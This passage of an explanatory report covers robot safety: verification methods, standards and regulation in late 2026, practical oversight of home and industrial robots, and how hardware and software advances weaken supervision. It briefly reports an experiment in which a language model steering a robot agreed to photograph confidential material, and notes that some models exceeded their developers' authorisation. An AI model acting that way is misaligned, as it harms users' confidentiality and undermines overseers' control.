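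Companies therefore try to certify a simpler system that can override the policy, such as Digit's safety controller. This works well for a fixed arm because the safety system only has to cut the power. But a legged robot needs its balance controller to reach a safe position, and that controller is often a learned policy too. Digit 5 also uses AI to detect people, so part of its safety system has the same problem as the policy it can override. Agility is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. The company wants the specification to require developers to measure how often their models fail and to keep monitoring them after the robots enter service.

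Mathematical proof of safety would be stronger than testing, and Frey and colleagues discuss several methods. One of them, reachability analysis, starts from situations that must never happen, such as a collision, and works backwards to find every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid them. Suppose a robot approaches a stationary person at speed v and can brake at a rate a. It can no longer avoid a collision once the distance is less than v²/(2a), which is 0.4 metres at 1 metre a second with braking of 1.25 metres per second squared. A robot that stays out of these unsafe states can always avoid the collision. The Hamilton-Jacobi version also allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as a push, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each, distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. A humanoid with 30 joints needs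 about 72 variables for its positions and speeds, which would give 10¹⁴⁴. Frey and colleagues report that researchers have used reachability analysis to reduce safety violations by four-legged robots with learned navigation.

A control barrier function checks only the robot's current state, so it needs much less computing power. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety, then require dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it must approach. Suppose h is the distance to a person minus half a metre, and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach a stationary person at up to 2 metres a second from 2.5 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres a second from 1 metre away. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the robot must back away at no less than 1.1 metres a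 second when they are 1 metre apart. A filter can apply this rule to a learned policy by changing each command only as much as necessary. It is hard to find a function for which the robot can always obey the rule, since a two-legged robot can't reverse instantly. Researchers have applied the method to navigation by two-legged robots.

Frey and colleagues say legged robots can still do substantially more than anyone can prove safe. Both methods need an accurate model of how the robot moves and a definition of a safe state. The model may be wrong on loose gravel, and the robot can't calculate its distance from a child it hasn't seen. Household work adds dangers that are harder to define. A robot that gently hands a toddler a pan of boiling water might not break any limit on speed, force or distance. Researchers are also working on statistical guarantees, which show that a failure is unlikely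 rather than impossible.

### Rules in force and on the way

No published international safety standard is designed for a robot that falls when it loses power. BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps in the existing ones. ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482 on service robots doesn't cover industry. These were the main rules and proposals in December 2026:

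| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robot arms and their installation | In use; revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need power to balance | Committee draft; publication due around mid-2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Stand-alone systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
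| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI built into regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028; separate route for machinery |
| Chinese standards system | Humanoid testing, parts, uses and safety | Consultation on draft guidelines closed on 23 September 2026 |
| Chinese ethics standard | Privacy, emotional dependence, accountability | Proposed on 2 December 2026 |
| US technical report R15.108 | Industrial robots that need power to balance | In preparation |

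ISO approved work on the safety standard ISO 25785-1 in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The standard had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026 and was still under committee review in September. Member countries will vote on it after that review. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, not homes, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A second part, on how to install such robots safely, has yet to be written. European standards bodies plan to adopt the first part, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

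ISO standards are voluntary. But companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea. Her association, an American trade body, leads work on the US technical report.

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess certain high-risk products. European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* includes among these safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A system that detects people and keeps learning in service would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the wording covers a network that stays fixed after training. Software that only controls how a robot folds towels isn't a safety component, so this requirement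 wouldn't cover it.

The AI Act has changed more, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its high-risk duties to the dates in the table. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for workplace safety and standards, says that the law appeared on 24 July 2026 and that its treatment of machinery was long contentious. The EU will now set the high-risk requirements for AI in machines through the Machinery Regulation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the European Commission must transfer the relevant requirements in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says manufacturers should in principle not need a second assessment under the AI Act, but must still meet the requirements. The Machinery Regulation will apply to robots for about 18 months before these AI requirements take effect.

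China is writing rules specifically for humanoids. In March 2026 it presented its first national system of humanoid standards, which includes a part on safety and ethics, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* (2026). Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) says later draft guidelines set a goal of having a coordinated system in place by 2028, with more than 200 companies helping to apply it.

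The proposed mandatory ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots and get a user's explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier, which could help investigators after an accident. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, joints and software, but the government's reason is their possible military use, not the safety of people nearby.

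In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety. Agility says members of both parties in Congress are promoting rules similar to the EU's. The company is helping to write both the US technical report and ISO 25785-1. It has more experience of the problem than most, but it also wants to sell robots that work without barriers, so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

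Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027 and expects it to carry the CE mark required for sale in the EU. The robot will be on sale for several months before the first international standard for such machines exists, if both the robot and the standard arrive on schedule.

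## Which component advances most affect safety and oversight

People have to supervise robots as well as make them physically safe, because a robot that never hurts anyone can still throw away important letters while tidying a desk. More general control policies probably weaken supervision most, because they make it harder to tell when a robot is doing the wrong thing. Better touch sensing and softer bodies mostly improve safety.

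### What oversight means in practice

A robot is under oversight if someone knows what it is doing, can tell when it goes wrong, can stop it in time, and is responsible for any harm. Any of these can fail while the others work. For example, a factory may stop a robot promptly but then argue with the manufacturer for months about who should pay for the harm.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark, divides the problem similarly. It measures whether a robot system stays within its rules, recovers from faults, leaves records an auditor can check, remains safe through updates and lets a person override it. Liu and colleagues add the question of authority. A robot might open a medicine cabinet safely, but somebody still has to decide whether it should when a visiting child asks.

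Stopping a robot in time means that

t_n + t_d + t_s < t_h

- t_n is the time until someone notices the problem.
- t_d is the time they take to react and get a command to the robot.
- t_s is the time the robot then needs to reach a safe state.
- t_h is the time until the harm happens.

When a remote operator watches several robots in turn, the number of robots per operator matters far more than the speed of the connection. A worker standing beside a robot might take one second to notice a problem and another to press the stop button. If the robot then needs 0.8 seconds to stop, the total is 2.8 seconds. If a remote operator instead watches ten robots in turn for five seconds each, a fault that starts at a random moment will go unseen for about 20 seconds on average. A robot walking at 1 metre a second could be 20 metres away by then. A network delay of 0.2 seconds adds little to that time.

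### How people supervise robots now

Companies combine several methods, each of which costs something in delay or privacy. The delays here are rough estimates:

| Method | Main purpose | Delay | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | Noticing problems and stopping the robot | Seconds, if someone is watching | Low |
| Remote operators | Guiding the robot through difficult jobs | Under a second once connected | Strangers can see inside the building |
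| Network link | Automatic alarms and remote stops | Under a second, unless the link fails | Sensor data leaves the site |
| Logs | Finding the cause and who is responsible | Hours or days after the event | The robot records everyone nearby |
| Software updates | Correcting a faulty policy | Hours to weeks | Developers need recordings to find the fault |

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that people would at first do most of the work of the company's home robot, NEO, by remote control, according to The Jerusalem Post. Yet The NESS (2025) quotes the company's website as saying that NEO "works autonomously by default". In an early press test described in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* on the Czech site SMARTmania, a person was controlling NEO's movements when it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

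The remote expert is a 1X employee in the United States who can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled, and only after the owner approves the connection by voice or phone. Rings on the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level. 1X promises to blur people and to let owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table. The robot also stays out of off-limits rooms when it is working alone, so it can't clean them.

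In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot can work better if owners share more data. Owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and 1X says it doesn't sell their data or use it to build profiles of them, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Børnich also acknowledges that there is always some risk of a security breach.

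These controls show the owner when a stranger is looking, but they don't provide supervision after the expert disconnects. If NEO then works while the owner is at the office, there may be nobody to notice a mistake. 1X reduces possible damage by limiting what the robot does. NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, and 1X has initially blocked cooking entirely.

The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell remote work, with workers miles away using robots to clean homes and hotels. It also recommends that the company disclose when a person is in control and protect operators' anonymity. Anonymity makes it harder to hold anyone responsible if an operator breaks a vase or reads a bank statement. The company could solve most of this problem by keeping a private record of who was connected and accepting liability.

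Rules for drones and self-driving cars are possible models for deciding who is responsible for a robot's actions. *Embodied AI*, a policy paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), describes EU rules that make a remote pilot responsible for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates by itself. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a company take the driver's place in law while a car drives itself. Regulators of household robots have no comparable tradition of licences and traffic law to build on. They also face awkward cases, such as an accident involving one company's new AI model in another company's old robot.

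Investigators need records to settle such cases. Perlo and colleagues recommend a "black box" that keeps the sensor readings from the minutes before an accident and, if possible, the robot's reasoning. If four cameras each produced 5 megabits a second, ten minutes of video would take up 1.5 gigabytes, and a working year of 4,000 hours would take up 36 terabytes. Keeping only the last few minutes takes less storage and is more private, but it may miss a mistake made an hour earlier, such as leaving a heater on. They also found that the EU's Machinery Regulation required companies to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act set a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The AI requirements for machines have since been moved to the Machinery Regulation, which may resolve the conflict.

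Software updates can correct faults but can also introduce them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, suggests that robots should receive updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charger. This would prevent a robot's behaviour from changing halfway through a job and make unauthorised updates harder. But an urgent correction might have to wait until the robot next charges, which could be three hours away, or a whole day if its battery lasts that long.

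### One advance at a time

To compare the components, imagine that each one improves while the others stay as they were in late 2026.

**More general policies** would reduce clumsy failures with unfamiliar objects, but they would also give a robot many more ways to go wrong. Vermeer and colleagues argue that general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones because anyone who misuses them has more actions to choose from. Mistakes also become harder to recognise. Opening a kitchen drawer would be an obvious fault in a robot vacuum cleaner, but a general-purpose robot may open one and take out a knife because it is making lunch.

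Automatic alarms have the same difficulty. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches nearly all of these but also goes off for 1% of harmless actions. It would give about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A robot that performs an action every ten seconds for 16 hours would set off about 58 false alarms a day, and its owner would soon stop checking. The problem is worse for more general robots because their normal behaviour is more varied.

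In *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, argues that companies must fix frequent failures to sell their robots. It therefore worries more about models that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. It estimates that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion for AI models for robots, and it knows of almost no funding dedicated to making them safe. The institute is asking for donations, so it has an interest in stressing this gap.

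**Language models as planners** would let robots carry out longer jobs. According to the Hindustan Times article, OpenAI's language model Astra wasn't designed for the physical world, but it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view. A planner that writes its plans in words could also help with oversight, because a person can read the plan and object before the robot moves. But the plan may leave out important details of how the robot will carry it out.

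Safety training for chatbots may not carry over to robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, agreed to photograph confidential material for a user while steering a robot, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. In 2026, some language models also went beyond what their developers had authorised. Responsibility becomes less clear too, because the planner, the policy and the robot may come from three companies.

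**On-board computing** removes the danger that a robot will freeze or fall when it loses its connection. It can also improve privacy, since camera images can stay in the home. But the developer loses control over how people use the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor requests, block harmful ones and withdraw a faulty version. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects models stored on robots to be harder to protect from misuse.

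A robot that computes everything on board can still have a network link. A stop command needs only a few bytes, so even a connection too slow for live video could carry it. British drone rules require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground if it loses communication, and regulators could require a robot to sit down in the same situation. The main difficulty is choosing how long the robot should wait before sitting down. If it sat down after every half-second dropout, it would be useless in a building with poor reception, but if it waited ten minutes, it could do a lot of damage in that time.

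**Stronger joints** increase the harm from crushing and impact, as the previous section explained. They also leave less time to stop the robot if its maker uses the extra strength for speed. A person can probably hold back or lift a robot as light as the 23-kilogram Sprout, but not one as strong and heavy as Digit 5. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting speed, range of motion and torque for some jobs, for example by limiting the grip strength of robots that care for elderly people. Greater strength barely changes how well people can tell what a robot is doing.

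**Better touch** mostly reduces risk. A robot can loosen its grip before it breaks a glass, or notice that its elbow is pressing against someone behind it. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control but still need reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. Touch readings would also give investigators a record of how hard the robot pressed. But touch sensors respond only after contact, so they can't prevent the first impact. They also make it practical to use robots for jobs such as washing people, where a mistake could be serious.

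**Lighter and softer materials** make impacts and falls less harmful, which also makes it safer to cut a robot's power. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body under a knitted suit. By the previous section's method, it would release about 220 joules in a fall, less than a quarter of Digit 5's total. But more families would let a soft robot into their home, where nobody is trained to supervise it.

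**Denser or refuellable energy sources** increase the risk of fire and let a robot work longer between human checks. An empty battery is a crude but reliable safeguard, because it stops a robot even when the network and the software have failed. Frey and colleagues say today's commercial four-legged robots can run for only 90 minutes to 6 hours on a battery, or travel 4 to 20 kilometres. A robot walking at 1 metre a second for 2.9 hours could be anywhere within about 10 kilometres of its starting point, an area of roughly 330 square kilometres. If it ran for 8 hours, the area would be almost eight times as large, and a lost robot would be much harder to find.

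Perlo and colleagues agree that limited batteries and on-board computers reduce risk for now, and that further research may remove these limits. But short battery life only limits harm that develops slowly, and a robot with an hour of charge can still flood a kitchen. In warehouses where robots can change their own batteries, this limit has already largely disappeared.

**Lower prices** mean more robots, and more of them with untrained owners. Even if each robot stays as safe as it is now, ten times as many robots will have about ten times as many accidents. Supervision also becomes more expensive relative to the robot. In the earlier cost example, the robot cost $12.50 per working hour and a tenth of one person's time added $3. If the robot's price and maintenance fell by four-fifths, it would cost $2.50 per hour, and owners could save more by removing the supervisor than from any further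 fall in the robot's cost.

| Advance | Hazards that rise | Hazards that fall | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general policies | Unforeseen actions and more kinds of misuse | Clumsy failures with unfamiliar objects | Much harder to tell when something is wrong |
| Language models as planners | Long series of unwanted actions | Misunderstood instructions | Plans are easier to read, but responsibility is less clear |
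| On-board computing | Misuse that the developer can't see | Failures when the connection drops | Harder to monitor or stop from a distance |
| Stronger joints | Crushing and harder impacts | Dropped loads | Less time to stop the robot, and no way to hold it back |
| Better touch | More jobs that involve touching people | Crushing grips and unnoticed contact | Easier to notice problems and investigate them |
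| Lighter, softer materials | Few direct ones | Impacts and falls | Safer to cut the power |
| Denser or refuellable energy | Fires and robots far from help | Robots stranded without power | Longer gaps between human checks |
| Lower prices | More incidents and more untrained owners | People having to do dangerous jobs | Less supervision for each robot |

### Combinations that matter more

A general policy, long endurance and independence from any network are much riskier together than separately, because each removes a different safeguard. A narrow robot that nobody can contact will at worst keep doing its one job badly. A general-purpose robot with a small battery soon stops, and one with a large battery and a good connection will usually obey an order to stop.

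This combination would also be very useful in forests, collapsed buildings and other places that often have no network. One compromise is a timer that makes the robot return or sit down after, say, an hour without contact, even if it has enough energy for eight. The timer is a weaker safeguard than an empty battery because it depends on software, but if it ran on a separate safety controller, it would still work when the policy made a mistake.

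Vermeer and colleagues come closest to ranking combinations of advances. They worry most about robots with high mobility, skilled hands and enough on-board computing to run artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). They warn that such robots could be "one software update" away from causing widespread harm. They don't list endurance, which is reasonable if they expect the harm within hours.

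Low prices and shared updates create a risk that many robots will fail at once. Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault on any day. If the faults are independent, about one robot fails each day on average, and repair crews can cope. If a shared update instead gives every robot the same fault once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, the average is the same, but all 10,000 fail on the same day. Anyone who gained unauthorised control of a connected fleet could also misuse many robots at once.

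Companies can reduce the risk by updating a few robots first, although this catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a new fault affected 1% of robots each day, a week's trial on 100 robots would almost certainly reveal it. If it affected only 1 in 10,000 a day, the same trial would have about a 7% chance of catching it. Staged updates also delay urgent corrections, so companies need a faster procedure for those. Perlo and colleagues note that China has introduced rules on remote updates for self-driving cars, partly because such updates can hide defects.

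It can also be hard to establish who is responsible when many machines fail together. In four RAND exercises, participants advised the US president after a simulated global cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone, and that many thought current means of response would be insufficient. Because the crisis was imagined, the exercises are better evidence of what officials would need to know than of how likely such an event is.

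Some combinations of advances make robots safer. A light, soft robot with good touch sensing and weak joints can make many mistakes without seriously hurting anyone it bumps into. But it could still leave a tap running or film something private.

### Which advance matters most?

No source ranks all eight advances, so this order is the author's own judgement. It starts with those that weaken oversight most:

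1. More general policies
2. Lower prices, especially with shared updates
3. On-board computing without a network
4. Language models as planners
5. Denser or refuellable energy
6. Stronger joints
7. Better touch
8. Lighter and softer materials

The order depends on how much supervision each advance removes and how easily people could restore it. General policies come first because nobody has a simple way to restore the supervision they remove. An engineer can add a stop link to a robot with on-board computing, or a timer to one with a large battery, but can't list everything a general-purpose robot should never do. Lower prices rank above on-board computing because they reduce supervision of every kind of robot, while a cheap radio link can restore much of the supervision that on-board computing removes. The last two advances mostly make robots safer.

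Stronger joints rank below general policies here because people can measure a robot's strength, limit it and put a fence around it, as factories have done for decades. A general policy makes customers want to take the same strong machine out of the fence. Someone who works beside robots could fairly put joints first, and would be right if the ranking were about how badly a single accident can injure someone. No policy can make a robot break a person's arm if the robot is too weak, and people have died in accidents with powerful industrial machines that could do only one job. Joints should rank first for oversight too if accident reports over the next few years show that most serious injuries came from robots doing exactly what they were supposed to do, but with too much force.

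### Should rules depend on what a robot can do?

Frey and colleagues propose that regulation become stricter as robots become more capable. They suggest minimal oversight for robots that only walk, moderate requirements for those that handle objects in one field, and comprehensive requirements for general handling and social interaction. This would avoid burdening simple machines and focus most regulatory effort on the top-ranked advance.

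Perlo and colleagues also want robots to pass safety tests before people can use them in public, with different requirements for a children's toy and a self-driving limousine. They think it is unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to run these tests.

*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviewed 67 care systems and found that 20 had no identifiable governance mechanism or were described in too little detail to tell. It argues that systems that can act on their own in a home need clear oversight, audit records, fail-safe behaviour and a way for people to override them. The review supports stricter rules for more capable robots, although some of the 20 systems may have had safeguards that weren't reported.

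One problem with the proposal is that a robot that only walks can still be dangerous or intrusive. Frey and colleagues report that some four-legged robots can carry up to 180 kilograms, and even a small one can carry a camera past a bedroom window. Minimal oversight would suit a light robot on a private site much better than a heavy one on a busy pavement. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want rules to depend on the setting as well as the robot's abilities. They would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices, but not in a military command centre.

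*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) proposes that a robot's obligations should instead depend on how deeply it is involved in people's lives. A companion robot for an elderly person may be weak and have few skills, but its owner may trust it, confide in it and suffer if the company switches it off. A welding arm is far stronger but doesn't call for protections of this kind. This is a good argument for adding rules on privacy and emotional dependence, but a poor reason to drop rules based on ability, because a robot can injure a stranger who has no relationship with it.

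Regulators would also have to decide when handling counts as "general". A company could call its robot a kitchen specialist while selling software that lets it do almost any household job. Vermeer and colleagues warn that even honest companies may design around the exact wording of a ban, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many robots. They also acknowledge that most restrictions have an economic cost.

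One proposal is that makers should include only the abilities a robot needs for its job and justify any they add. For example, a robot that never has to pick anything up shouldn't have hands. This works well for the specialised machines that proponents of the narrow-use-first view expect, but it conflicts with the main reason for buying a general-purpose robot, which is that the owner doesn't know in advance every job it will do.

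Software updates are the hardest problem for capability-based rules, because they can move a robot into a stricter category overnight without any change to its body. It would be better for regulators to approve each combination of robot, software and setting, and to require a new assessment when an update adds a different kind of job. A company would then need fresh approval for an update that allowed its warehouse robot to cook, but not for one that helped it recognise more kinds of box. Classifying robots by everything their bodies might one day do would put nearly every humanoid with hands under the strictest rules from the start. Companies could easily avoid the rules if regulators looked only at the software on the day of sale.
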